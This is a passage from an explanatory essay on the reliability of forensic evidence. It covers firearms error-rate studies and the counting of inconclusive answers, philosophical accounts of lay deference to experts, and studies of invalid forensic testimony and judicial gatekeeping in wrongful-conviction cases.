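The Department of Justice defended these studies. Many used barrels or other parts made one after another in a factory, which leave unusually similar marks, so the task could be harder than normal casework. Examiners in real cases also receive bullets in groups. These points are sensible, but the results suggest that whether the right gun is always in the group matters more. In four closed-set studies, examiners made two false matches in more than 10,000 answers and called only 0.2 percent inconclusive.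 When the right gun was sometimes missing, examiners made false matches roughly 100 times as often and called more than a third of the comparisons where it was missing inconclusive.

The Department's appeal to the whole body of research has the same problem. It counted about 20 firearms studies and put their false positive rates between zero and just over 1 percent, although its table includes one of 1.7 percent. Several of the table's rates are shares of declared matches, as the Department acknowledged in its notes. In a 2013 study from Miami-Dade, for example, examiners had to match 15 bullets to a set of pistols, but the right pistol was missing for two of them. The Department gave the error rate as 0.40 percent, because 11 of 2,745 declared matches were false. PCAST considered only the two bullets without a matching pistol, for which four of 192 conclusive answers were false matches,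 a rate of 2.1 percent.

The 2.1 percent figure is more relevant to an innocent defendant, whose gun did not fire the bullet. Most of the matches in the Department's total involved bullets fired from pistols in the set, where examiners had little opportunity to match them to the wrong gun.

The study PCAST accepted came from the Ames Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in Iowa, in 2014. The Ames researchers fired 25 new 9-millimetre Ruger pistols and gave each of 218 examiners 15 separate problems. In each problem, the examiner compared one cartridge case with three from a known pistol. Unknown to the examiners, the pistol was the right one in five problems and the wrong one in ten. The comparisons with the wrong pistol came out as follows:

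- 1,421 eliminations, meaning that the examiner correctly ruled the pistol out
- 735 inconclusive answers
- 22 false matches

Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. Each had about ten chances to make one, so these five were wrong about 40 percent of the time. The other 213 made two false matches in roughly 2,100 comparisons, or about one in 1,000. Picking out the worst performers afterwards exaggerates the gap, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain why five people made 20 of the errors.

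The Justice Department took this clustering as a reason not to apply the average to everyone, and it is right that most of the examiners did very well. But a juror cannot tell whether the witness is one of the 213 or one of the five, and credentials would not help, because all of them were practising or retired examiners with suitable training. Regular tests with known answers could identify the weak examiners.

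PCAST withheld its approval of firearms comparison because it wanted at least two properly designed studies. The Ames Laboratory has since run a second study for the FBI, with bullets as well as cartridge cases, although PCAST had asked for studies by separate groups. The dispute over how to count inconclusive answers applies to both studies.

### Three error rates from the same answers

The 22 false matches in the first Ames study can yield an error rate of 1.0, 1.5 or 35 percent.

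| How to treat an inconclusive answer | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As acceptable | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0 percent |
| Leave it out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5 percent |
| As wrong | (22 + 735) / 2,178 | 35 percent |

The Justice Department listed the 1.0 percent figure. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not linked anyone to a crime, and some cartridge cases may carry too little detail for a definite answer. Some laboratories also let examiners rule out a gun only on very strong grounds. There is also a statistical argument for this count. A juror who hears about a match should compare how often examiners declare one when the gun fired the cartridge case with how often they do so when it did not, and the totals behind both rates should include inconclusive answers.

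PCAST preferred 1.5 percent because it wanted juries to hear the error rate among conclusive answers. Leaving out the 735 inconclusive answers amounts to assuming that examiners forced to decide would have done as well on those comparisons as on the rest. That is optimistic if the comparisons they left undecided were the harder ones.

Some critics would count the inconclusive answers as errors, because these cartridge cases came from different guns and the correct conclusion was elimination. They worry that examiners who know they are being tested can protect their scores by avoiding difficult decisions, and that the same examiners might give a definite answer in a real case, with a detective waiting. Nobody knows how many of the 735 inconclusive answers would then have become false matches, but if one in ten had, the false positive rate would have been 4.4 percent of all comparisons instead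 of 1.0 percent.

In a 2005 FBI study, examiners made 704 comparisons between cartridge cases or bullets from different pistols and declared no false matches, but they called 97 percent of the comparisons inconclusive. They reached a conclusion in only 18, and no errors in 18 tests is compatible with an error rate of about 15 percent. When the items came from the same pistol, examiners were inconclusive in only three of 16 comparisons. An inconclusive answer in this study was therefore about five times as common when the pistols were different, and it should have counted in a suspect's favour.

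Telling jurors that firearms examiners are wrong 35 percent of the time would be misleading. They would probably think that examiners accuse one innocent gun owner in three, when in the Ames study the figure was about one in 99. The 35 percent is better understood as the share of wrong guns that examiners failed to rule out. This matters to an innocent suspect counting on the laboratory to clear him, but it is not the risk of a false match. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by reporting all three counts, so that a court can calculate the rate relevant to the case.

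### Where measurement supports the practitioners

The fingerprint studies support much of what practitioners say about trained judgement. They found low error rates, though how low depends on the study and the difficulty of the print. For firearms, the Ames results make it hard to argue that examiners are guessing. People still disagree about how often examiners would be wrong in ordinary casework, and whether two studies from one laboratory are enough evidence.

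The practitioners' case is much weaker for shoeprints. Lesley Hammer, a leading researcher in the field, confirmed to PCAST that nobody had published a test of whether examiners can trace a print to one particular shoe from its scratches and wear. Researchers at West Virginia University were then running the first such test.

Hair specialists told PCAST that their error rate was unknown, but that this did not make their discipline "any less scientific". They pointed to a century of anthropological papers on how hair varies between people and across one person's head. PCAST considered that research an encouraging start, but it does not measure how often an examiner will match a hair to the wrong person.

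For bite marks, one respondent sent PCAST a paper on whether examiners agree when they measure dental casts, but it did not involve any bites. The National District Attorneys Association defended the method by describing forensic dentists' medical training, their experience of reading X-rays and their certifying board's rigorous examination. It also dismissed the studies of bites on cadavers as badly designed, but cited none that showed dentists getting the right answer. The Department of Justice, in a statement otherwise devoted to defending forensic examiners, noted that its own laboratories do not practise bite-mark analysis.

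## The view that lay people deferred on the wrong grounds

The district attorneys who defended bite-mark evidence by citing dentists' training and certification were relying on the same indirect cues as the jurors at trial. Philosophers and legal scholars have long studied how people without expertise decide which experts to trust. Few of them had forensic science in mind, but their work suggests another account of the crisis, in which jurors and judges had to depend on somebody and chose whom to trust by signs that had little to do with accuracy.

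### Why deference can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed some of the things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. If an expert has good reasons for a claim, and a layperson has good reasons to think the expert does, the layperson has good reason to believe the claim too. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

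Scientists also defer to each other. Hardwig described a 1983 physics paper that had 99 authors and drew on perhaps 50 person-years of data collection. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it.

Hardwig expected laypeople to catch only the more obvious quacks. They could also refuse to defer if they suspected an expert of lying, having a stake in the outcome or covering for colleagues. He thought such suspicions mattered less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and expose the mistakes. Bite-mark comparison had little of this protection, because forensic dentists seldom tested one another on bite marks whose source was known.

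Hardwig noted in a footnote that experts are more likely than laypeople to be right, provided that long study is both necessary and effective for answering the question. Jurors could see that a dentist had studied bite marks for years, but not whether such study helped anyone identify a biter, which is the issue PCAST later called foundational validity. A juror in 1985 could therefore defer for sensible reasons and still be wrong, and Hardwig granted that this would sometimes happen.

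In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts deserve this trust at all, citing evidence that they have much the same biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate. This doubt goes too far for fingerprints, because the experts in the 2011 Australian experiment did much better than the novices. But Mizrahi's argument does mean that a juror needs evidence about the particular field, not just about experts in general.

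### Teaching jurors or asking them to defer

Judge Learned Hand pointed out in 1901 that jurors need experts because they lack the relevant knowledge, yet they must choose between experts who disagree. Edward Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* (2022) describes two solutions that Joseph Miller and Ronald Allen set out in 1993. The expert can teach the jurors enough to decide for themselves, or the jurors can defer to the expert's opinion.

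American law mostly assumes that experts educate judges and jurors. Oklahoma's standard instruction, for example, tells jurors that they need not give up their own judgement because of a witness's training or experience. Cheng doubts that education can work in the time a trial allows. He also warns that judges and jurors who learn a little science may become too confident to defer but still know too little to decide well.

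Anyone who looked at the dentists' models in *Marx* still had to take the dentists' word for what the resemblance meant, although the judges thought they had chosen education over deference.

Even a correct verdict may be a problem if jurors reached it this way. Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, imagined asking twelve people with no mathematical training to decide whether Andrew Wiles had really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, after hearing from mathematicians on both sides. They might well pick the right side, but if they chose the mathematician who seemed more confident, and could not tell whether confidence was a good guide, their verdict would be true but unjustified. This matters to defendants because jurors who convict a guilty person on such grounds would also convict an innocent one if the prosecution's expert seemed more confident.

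### What jurors could see in a bite-mark witness

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two rival experts, and discussed five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of getting answers right

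Suppose that in 1985 a board-certified dentist tells a jury that the defendant's teeth made a bite mark. The jurors try to use all five.

Lay people start with the dentist's arguments. Goldman called a statement exoteric if a novice can check it and esoteric if only an expert can. The claim that the cast resembles the bruise is exoteric, but claims about how the skin distorted and how rare such a fit is are esoteric. Because the dentist is right about everything lay people can check, they are inclined to believe the rest.

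Goldman thought that novices could also learn from watching experts argue, because an expert who can answer every objection probably knows more than one who cannot. But a prosecution dentist challenged in 1985 could have cited the paper that Rawson and his colleagues had published a year earlier, with its odds of one in six trillion. Unless the defence spotted the flaw in the calculation, more than 25 years before dental scans contradicted it, the dentist could have won the argument with a worthless number.

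A quick, smooth answer is an even weaker sign of knowledge. Goldman credits Brewer with the point that demeanour is especially untrustworthy when people will pay highly for it, as they do in an adversarial legal system. Lawyers choose their own experts and can avoid those who hesitate in front of a jury.

The jurors also hear about the dentist's credentials. Judges screen experts' qualifications before allowing them to testify, partly because of what Saks (2023) describes as a long-held fear that lay people give experts too much weight. Under Rule 702, an expert can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education.

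Goldman treated credentials as a form of agreement. A certifying board approves candidates who have mastered the methods and accepted the beliefs that its members consider fundamental. If the board is wrong about bite marks, its certificate shows that the dentist has learned the same mistake. Genuine dental qualifications may mislead jurors further, because the witness can treat teeth and identify a body from dental records, and jurors may assume that this skill extends to interpreting bruises.

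Credentials can still be good evidence if they come from experts whose own competence has been verified. Goldman suggested that novices could first verify a few experts through their results, and then reasonably trust the people those experts had trained or recommended. No one had verified the first generation of bite-mark examiners in this way.

Evidence of bias would have been easier for the jury to understand. Goldman cited a 1999 study of cancer drug research, which found that 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A defence lawyer could look for a similar financial bias by asking the dentist about fees and earlier work for prosecutors. But a dentist who charged little and earned a living from ordinary patients would seem almost disinterested.

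Goldman was more concerned about a bias that affects a whole field, because it is harder for novices to detect. Every forensic dentist who compared bite marks, including those who testified for the defence, had some reason to want courts to accept the method. A sincere dentist could also lean towards a match after hearing whom the police suspected. Questions about money would not reveal either problem.

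### When six experts agree

The jurors might be more impressed if several dentists agreed, but whether they should be depends on how each dentist reached the conclusion. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A hundred followers repeating his opinion provide no more evidence than he does alone.

He demonstrated this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the defendant made the bite, and let X and Y be two dentists who both believe it. The weight of their combined opinion is the chance that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that both would believe it if it were false. This is the product of two ratios:

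- **What X's opinion is worth alone:** P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)
- **What Y adds:** P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, because the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

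To see how much this matters, suppose that the defendant is one of 100 equally plausible people. Six examiners all declare a match. Each never misses a true match, but wrongly matches an innocent person one time in six, roughly the rate in the better bite-mark experiments. The prior odds against the defendant are 99 to 1, and PCAST's formula gives these results:

| How the six reached their opinions | Chance that all six would match an innocent person | Bayes factor | Probability that the defendant made the bite |
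|---|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 1 in 46,656 | 46,656 | 99.8 percent |
| One judged and five copied | 1 in 6 | 6 | 6 percent |
| Each judged separately, but some wounds mislead everyone | About 1 in 10 | About 10 | 9 percent |

In all three cases, the jury would hear six experts agree. In the first, all six would have to make the same mistake separately, and the chance of that is one-sixth to the sixth power. In the second, a single mistake is enough to make all six wrong.

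The last row is probably closest to what happens when honest dentists examine the same photographs. It assumes that in one case in ten, stretched skin makes the wound fit an innocent person's teeth well enough to fool every examiner. Their other mistakes are independent, and each examiner's overall error rate is still one in six. Six examiners almost never all make independent mistakes in the same case, so when all six are wrong, the cause is almost always stretched skin. Adding more examiners does not help, because even 60 could not raise the Bayes factor above 10.

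Forensic dentists often disagreed when Freeman and Pretty tested them, but jurors may see more agreement than exists, because lawyers decide which experts to call. If a prosecutor asked 12 dentists about an innocent suspect, and each had a one-in-six chance of declaring a match, the prosecutor could expect to find two who did. The jury might then hear only from those two.

Goldman described two ways another expert's agreement can add evidence. The second expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or can look for objections to the first expert's reasons. Jurors cannot judge how well a dentist did either. But they can understand the answers to questions about whether the second dentist knew the first one's conclusion, whether the two had studied under the same people, and whether anyone else had declined to declare a match. A lawyer has to ask these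 questions for them.

### A record with hidden mistakes

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best source of evidence. Novices can later check some predictions that they couldn't judge when the expert made them. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. Someone who keeps getting such answers right, especially where there are many possible wrong answers, probably has real expertise.

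Bite-mark cases seldom tested whether the dentist was right. The dentist gave an opinion, the jury convicted, and the case ended. A dentist might count the conviction as a success, but the jury had often convicted partly because of the dentist's testimony. A long list of convictions can therefore show that a witness is persuasive without showing that the witness is right. Richard Souviron was already famous for the Bundy case when he testified against Charles McCrory in 1985. Even if he had been right about Bundy, jurors could not infer from one success how often he was wrong.

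DNA testing eventually let lay people check the experts' conclusions in some bite-mark cases, but in Keith Harward's case it came more than 30 years after his first trial.

The FBI fingerprint witness in *United States v. Baines*, who claimed an error rate of one in 11 million because he knew of only one mistake, had a far larger record than any dentist. But the number of known mistakes depends on two things, how often examiners make mistakes and how often anyone discovers them. The witness had measured only the two multiplied together:

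known mistakes / identifications = error rate × share of mistakes discovered

If people discovered every mistake, the error rate was one in 11 million. If they discovered one mistake in 1,000, there were about 1,000 wrong identifications and the error rate was one in 11,000. If they discovered one in 10,000, there were about 10,000 wrong identifications and the error rate was one in 1,100. The witness would have known of a single mistake in each case, so nobody could tell from his record which rate was right.

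Most mistakes would probably stay hidden. A person whom the FBI wrongly identifies will deny leaving the print, but so will many guilty people. If the jury believes the examiner, the conviction seems to confirm the identification. Spanish authorities checked the print in the Mayfield case, but prints from ordinary burglaries are much less likely to get such scrutiny.

The error rate in the FBI's later black-box study is not directly comparable with the witness's, because his was based on identifications and the study's on comparisons of different people's prints. Still, the study found six times as many mistakes in a few thousand comparisons with known answers as had been found in 11 million real identifications.

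Blaming jurors for all this would be unfair. Goldman acknowledged that jurors cannot investigate an expert's record themselves, and in bite-mark cases nobody had collected a useful one. Hardwig advised people who cannot choose between divided experts to suspend belief if possible. Jurors in a criminal trial can do something close to that by treating the expert's opinion as unproven, since the prosecution has to prove guilt. But they are unlikely to do so if every cue they can see suggests that the witness is trustworthy.

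### Asking what the expert community believes

Cheng would give jurors an easier question. They would decide, for example, whether the relevant scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, rather than whether it does. Jurors would have to accept any consensus the community has reached on a factual matter. Where there is no consensus, they would decide for themselves, preferably by choosing between positions that experts hold.

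This differs from *Frye*, under which a judge looks for general acceptance of a technique and then leaves the jury free to believe or reject the expert. Cheng would have the jury look for the consensus and be bound by it. He thinks laypeople can do this well because they would be judging what scientists believe, not whether the scientists are right. He also argues that a community's view is less prone to bias and chance than one witness's opinion.

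His proposal would have prevented some obvious mistakes. In a 1940s paternity suit, jurors found that Charlie Chaplin was the father although blood tests had ruled him out, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. The outcry led to a model law under which a man was not the father if all the experts agreed that the tests excluded him.

Bite marks are a harder test for Cheng's rule, since he concedes that under it bite-mark experts "would have gone historically unchecked". He answers that criticising the rule for this would be hindsight, because no other rule in use at the time did better and courts cannot be blamed for problems that nobody knows about. He argues that judges are not equipped to do research, and that any blame belongs to the expert communities or to researchers in related fields who failed to raise the alarm.

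Fearnhead had warned courts about bite marks in 1960, however, and Whittaker had published his examiners' poor results in 1975. Cheng's rule would have ignored these warnings because they fell short of a consensus, and he accepts that it would also have ignored early critics of handwriting comparison. He argues, correctly, that judges cannot tell which mavericks are right, but under his rule an innocent defendant has to wait until the critics have persuaded enough of their colleagues.

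The result in 1985 would also have depended on whom the court counted as the community. Forensic dentists alone would probably have endorsed the method, and jurors would then have had to accept that bite marks can identify people. This would have been worse for the defendant than the ordinary rules, which at least let jurors doubt it. Most statisticians and scientists who study skin had probably never considered the question, so if the court had included them, there would have been no consensus and the jury would have had to judge the dentist, as under the ordinary rules.

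Even a sound consensus would not have settled whether a particular set of teeth made the wound. Cheng discusses a similar limit with eyewitnesses. Jurors would accept psychologists' findings about eyewitnesses in general, but would still decide whether to believe the one in front of them. In a bite-mark case, they would still need some way to judge the individual dentist.

Cheng argues that courts no longer owed traditional practitioners deference after the reports of 2009 and 2016, because the wider scientific community was by then openly disputing their methods. He would still have judges admit the evidence and let jurors decide while the experts remained divided. Practitioners would regain deference for work that followed new standards based on the reviewers' recommendations. Courts would decide case by case which outside groups belong to the relevant community.

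Goldman's work on independence suggests that a large community deserves more trust than a small one only if its members can independently notice when the others are wrong. Forensic dentists learned from one another and rarely had outsiders check their work, so they had little chance of noticing each other's mistakes. A court could ask how a community's members had tested their shared belief before treating their agreement as evidence.

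Cheng's critics have objected more to his treatment of judges. In Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng’s Consensus Rule*, a lawyer complained that the proposal would abandon gatekeeping, which the U.S. Supreme Court and the drafters of Rule 702 had repeatedly endorsed. The social scientist Robert Evans wanted judges to keep the admissibility hearing but use it to work out what the expert community believes, then decide who may testify and how much weight the testimony deserves. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) also gave judges the task of finding the consensus. A judge could at least do this before the jury heard a confident witness. But a judge in 1985 who consulted only forensic dentists would still have admitted the bite-mark testimony.

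## The view that courts and the adversary process failed

Cheng argued that courts cannot be blamed for problems that nobody knew about. Critics of the courts answer that judges and lawyers could have found the problems by asking simple questions, such as how often an examiner had been wrong and how the examiner knew. *Up to the Courts* quotes a judge who asked an expert witness for his error rate. The witness said it was zero, because every case he had testified in had ended in a conviction. A person without scientific training can see that a conviction does not prove the testimony was correct.

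On this view, jurors trusted bad testimony because the judges and lawyers whose job was to expose it failed to do so. Many of them had reasons not to try. Judges could follow earlier rulings, defence lawyers often had no money for an expert, and prosecutors wanted to win.

### What the transcripts of wrongful convictions contain

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, identified 156 people later cleared by DNA testing whose trials had included testimony from prosecution forensic analysts, and obtained transcripts for 137. In 82 of these trials, or 60 percent, an analyst gave invalid testimony, meaning a conclusion that misstated the data or had no data to support it. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts in 25 states, so a few bad analysts cannot account for the result.

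Much of the invalid testimony concerned serology, the typing of blood and other body fluids. The science behind it was sound, and some of the mistakes were easy to spot. In Perry Mitchell's case, the semen came from a man with a blood group that 35 percent of people share. The analyst halved that figure and told the jury that only 17.5 percent of men could have left the semen. The right figure was 35 percent, because the blood group is equally common in men and women. In 1987 Glen Woodall's lawyer objected to the same mistake in a West Virginia court. The judge allowed the number and said, "That's something the jury will have to determine."

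Gary Dotson's lawyer could have exposed a more serious mistake by asking about the victim's blood type. At the 1979 rape trial in Illinois, an analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which 11 percent of white people share. But the victim also had type B blood, so all the type B material in the sample could have been hers, and any man could have left the semen.

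At Drew Whitley's trial, the examiner was careful on the main point, but the prosecutor misstated her testimony. She told the jury that hair fragments from a stocking mask were too small for her to call them consistent with Whitley's hair. When the judge asked whether she could say they were his, she agreed that she could not. The prosecutor then told the jury that she had "no doubt" they were. Whitley's lawyer asked for a mistrial, and the judge told the jurors that he remembered her saying she could not identify the hairs, but that their own memory would prevail. Deference to an expert does not explain the misstatement, since the prosecutor was contradicting her.

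Defence experts testified in only 19 of the 137 trials. Garrett and Neufeld found no invalid testimony from these experts, who often pointed out flaws in the prosecution analysts' claims.

The sample contains only wrongful convictions, mostly for rapes tried in the 1980s, so it cannot show how common invalid testimony was. Garrett and Neufeld also did not claim that the testimony caused the convictions, since the juries had almost always heard other evidence. Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, and he and Garrett had both represented some of the people in the study.

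In *Forensic Testimony Archaeology*, Morgan (2023) objected to how Garrett and Neufeld had judged serology, which accounted for 57 of the 82 trials with invalid testimony. Garrett and Neufeld faulted analysts for ignoring the chance that the victim's blood type had hidden that of the man who left the semen. Morgan replied that laboratories at the time considered sperm seen under a microscope enough reason to expect the man's type to show. Excluding every serology finding would still leave at least 25 trials with invalid testimony, or 18 percent of the 137.

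### Morgan's count of who made the errors

Morgan's own study, funded by the Justice Department, covered 732 wrongful convictions that the National Registry of Exonerations had linked to false or misleading forensic evidence. He separated the mistakes of examiners from those of lawyers and judges, and found that lawyers or judges had mishandled forensic evidence in 516 cases. His counts include:

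- 210 cases in which an independent review of the evidence could have mattered and the defence did not have one
- 91 in which a prosecutor mischaracterised the evidence
- 82 in which the defence failed to present evidence that pointed to innocence
- 37 in which a judge did not review a new technique
- 26 in which a judge allowed faulty testimony

These numbers support the critics of the courts, but less strongly than the total of 516 suggests. A mistake by a lawyer or judge was the only error involving forensic evidence in just 46 cases. In the rest, somebody had usually also made a mistake in the laboratory, on the witness stand or in handling the evidence. The registry also leaves out every trial in which a good cross-examination led to an acquittal, so it can't be used to measure how often the adversary process works. The total is also uncertain, because Morgan gives the number of examinations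 that lawyers or judges mishandled as 625 in his text but 266 in his table by discipline.

How much blame the courts deserve also depends on the forensic method. *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023), a National Institute of Justice summary of Morgan's work, reports that 73 percent of the 44 bite-mark examinations contained a wrong identification or classification. The figure for fingerprint examinations was 18 percent, and almost all of those errors involved fraud or uncertified examiners who had broken basic rules. A better defence lawyer might have persuaded the jury to reject a dentist's false match, but could not have made bite-mark comparison reliable.

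### Precedent in place of evidence

A judge ruling on a familiar method can look up what other judges decided. Courts admitted bite marks in this way after *People v. Marx*, and some went further with hair comparison. According to the Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy (2013), Kentucky's highest court remarked that judges could take judicial notice that hair comparison was admissible, which meant accepting the point without proof or a *Daubert* hearing.

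A second ruling that cites the first contains no new evidence about whether hair examiners are accurate. Agreement among twenty courts that follow one another is therefore no stronger evidence than the first ruling, just as the followers in Goldman's example add no evidence by agreeing with their guru. Following precedent still usually makes sense, because it treats similar cases alike and saves courts from hearing the same arguments repeatedly.

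Judges also admitted methods with hardly any history, so precedent cannot be the whole explanation. Morgan's cases include one identification from a lip print and four from ear prints. In a California child abuse case, a doctor called a test based on his own research "accurate and infallible", and the trial judge did not examine whether other scientists accepted it. The test was invalid, and two couples went to prison largely because of it.

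When judges did ask whether a method was generally accepted, the answer varied with the people they consulted. In 2007 a Maryland judge, Susan Souder, excluded fingerprint evidence in the murder case against Brian Rose. She called the method a "subjective, untested, unverifiable identification procedure that purports to be infallible". Prosecutors took the case to federal court, where Judge Catherine Blake admitted the fingerprints in 2009. She found that the relevant scientific community generally accepted the method and that misidentifications were very rare.

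Souder had good reason to complain about the lack of testing, since the FBI did not publish its black-box study until 2011. But that study supported Blake's view of the error rate, and Rose, whose DNA was also on the vehicle, pleaded guilty. A judge who excludes every untested method will sometimes exclude a good one. Critics of the courts can accept this, because exclusion gives people who want to use a method a reason to test it.

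### Money and the control of laboratories

Most defendants in serious cases cannot pay for an expert, and Garrett and Neufeld reported that courts frequently refused to pay for one. Most states did not routinely fund forensic experts for poor defendants. A lawyer without an expert might not know which question to ask, even if the question was simple.

Having a defence expert did not always prevent a conviction. At Gerald Davis's trial in West Virginia, the state's serologist, Fred Zain, dismissed blood-group markers that could not have come from Davis as a false reading caused by bacteria. The defence expert, who was paid $100 for his work in the case, testified that the semen was certainly not Davis's, but the jury convicted him. West Virginia's highest court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the scientific evidence did not conclusively prove Davis innocent, although the prosecution had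 to prove him guilty at trial.

Law enforcement agencies ran the vast majority of the more than 350 American crime laboratories. Some analysts in the transcripts said they ran only the tests police or prosecutors had requested. In 13 of the 137 cases, forensic evidence helpful to the defendant was later found to have been concealed.

However, police control cannot explain the failure of bite-mark comparison. Morgan found that bite-mark examiners were almost always independent consultants, which also meant no laboratory supervised them. Taking laboratories away from the police might make analysts more neutral, but someone would still have to check their work.

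### Stricter judges in civil cases

If judges were simply unable to assess science, they should have been equally lenient with everyone. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, compared civil and criminal cases to test this. He collected almost 1,600 opinions from July 1993 to August 1999 that cited *Daubert*. He examined all the criminal cases, and his assistant examined a random half of the civil ones.

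| Challenged expert | Result in federal appeals courts | Result in federal trial courts |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution's expert | Defendant won 6 of 67 challenges | Judge excluded none of 12 and limited one |
| Criminal defendant's expert | Defendant lost 44 of 54 appeals against exclusion | Prosecution won 28 of 42 challenges |
| Civil plaintiff's expert | Civil defendant won nearly two-thirds | Civil defendant won nearly two-thirds |

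Even the six defence victories in the appeals courts mostly achieved little. Only one reversed a conviction because the prosecution's expert evidence was unreliable, and that evidence came from a portable breath tester. In three of the others, the court held that the expert's testimony had exceeded what was allowed but that the error was harmless.

The gap was narrower in state courts, where most criminal trials take place. Criminal defendants there won about a quarter of their challenges to prosecution experts, while civil defendants won 40 percent of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts.

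Risinger acknowledged that such figures do not prove a double standard. Prosecutors might offer better evidence than civil plaintiffs, or criminal defendants might object to everything. Appeals courts also defer to trial judges and never see cases that end in acquittal. His trial-court sample avoids some of these problems but has only 12 challenges to prosecution experts. Other scholars noticed the same pattern. *A Tale of Two Dauberts* cites Margaret Berger, who saw rigorous gatekeeping in civil cases and no sign of it in criminal ones.

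In the six years before *Daubert*, federal trial judges cited *Frye* in 17 civil opinions and 12 criminal ones. In the six years after it, they cited *Daubert* in 584 civil opinions and 65 criminal ones. Money is one likely reason for this gap. A company facing a large claim can pay lawyers and scientists to attack the other side's expert, but few criminal defendants can. Politics may have mattered too. Risinger noted that Peter Huber's 1991 book *Galileo's Revenge*, which popularized the phrase "junk science", dealt almost entirely with unfairness to civil defendants.

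### Whether doubt was available at the time

Under the deference view, judges have an excuse if they had no better evidence than an expert's credentials and the agreement of the expert's colleagues. That excuse is weaker if doubts had already been published, as they had been for hair comparison.

In *Knoll v. State*, in 1882, an expert testified that hair from a suspect's wheelbarrow matched the victim's. The appeal court reversed the decision and called such evidence "of a most dangerous character", according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison*. In 1978 Minnesota's highest court criticised testimony from Barry Gaudette, who had used his own research to put the chance that hairs were not the defendant's at one in 4,500. The judges objected to the suggestion of mathematical precision. Four years later, a Texas appeals court let stand a claim that the chance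 of a coincidental hair match was one in 15 billion.

In the 1970s the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, a federal agency, sponsored proficiency tests for between 235 and 240 crime laboratories. The laboratories did worst on hair. On four of the five hair samples, most laboratories gave a wrong answer, and on one sample as many as 67 percent did. These figures are shares of laboratories that gave a wrong answer, not false positive rates. Still, the results gave any lawyer who knew of them an obvious reason to ask how an examiner had performed on such a test.

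A federal judge in Oklahoma used those results in *Williamson v. Reynolds* (1995). Ron Williamson was on death row for murder, partly because of hair comparison, and had asked the federal court to review his conviction. Slides on the National Academies website quote the judge's conclusion that the court had been "unsuccessful in its attempts to locate any indication" that hair testimony met any of the *Daubert* requirements. He reached this view from published work, 21 years before PCAST did.

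In 1997 the appeals court reversed him on this point, holding that a federal court reviewing a state conviction must ask whether the trial was fundamentally unfair, not whether the evidence satisfied *Daubert*. The ruling did not settle whether hair examiners were accurate. Williamson still got his new trial because his lawyer had defended him inadequately, and in 1999 DNA testing cleared him and his co-defendant, Dennis Fritz.

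*Williamson* is strong evidence that a judge without scientific training could find the problem, but weaker evidence that most trial judges would have, since they rely on the lawyers to bring them material and usually have less time. Still, because the prosecution wanted to use the testimony, a trial judge could have asked it for the error rate and excluded the testimony if there was none, without having to prove that hair comparison was unreliable.

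For bite marks, the courts had even less excuse, because Whittaker had published his examiners' results in the same year as *Marx*. For fingerprints and firearms, judges could have noticed that large tests were missing, but they had much less evidence that examiners were often wrong.

Jurors heard only what the lawyers and the judge let them hear, so the deference view still explains their behaviour fairly well. Deference is a weaker excuse for judges and lawyers, who could have asked for the evidence.

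### What courts did after the reports

The 2009 report did not lead courts to exclude the methods it criticised. In 2013 the Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy noted that the state's precedents still allowed evidence from many of them.

Some judges let examiners testify but limited the conclusions they could state, a compromise older than the reports. In 1999 a federal judge in Massachusetts let a handwriting examiner point out similarities between two documents but not say that the same person had written both.

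Maryland's highest court applied a similar limit to firearms evidence in June 2023. An examiner had told the jury, without qualification, that bullets from a crime scene came from Kobina Abruquah's gun. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, Chief Justice Fader (2023) wrote for four of the seven justices that the trial judge should not have allowed this unqualified testimony. White (2023), in *Limits Imposed on Ballistics Evidence by MD Supreme Court*, reported that the court granted a new trial.

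The justices had much better studies than earlier courts. The ABA Journal's *Expert can’t offer ‘unqualified opinion’ that crime scene bullets match suspect’s gun* reports that they considered the first Ames study and its follow-up, and described the error rates in both as "in the low single digits". They also noted the large share of inconclusive answers. According to Newsday's *Maryland's highest court limits use of ballistics evidence at trials*, Fader stressed "the lack of evidence that study results are reflective of actual casework". Whether study results reflect casework is the kind of question the critics wanted judges to ask, and the justices could consider it without comparing any bullets.

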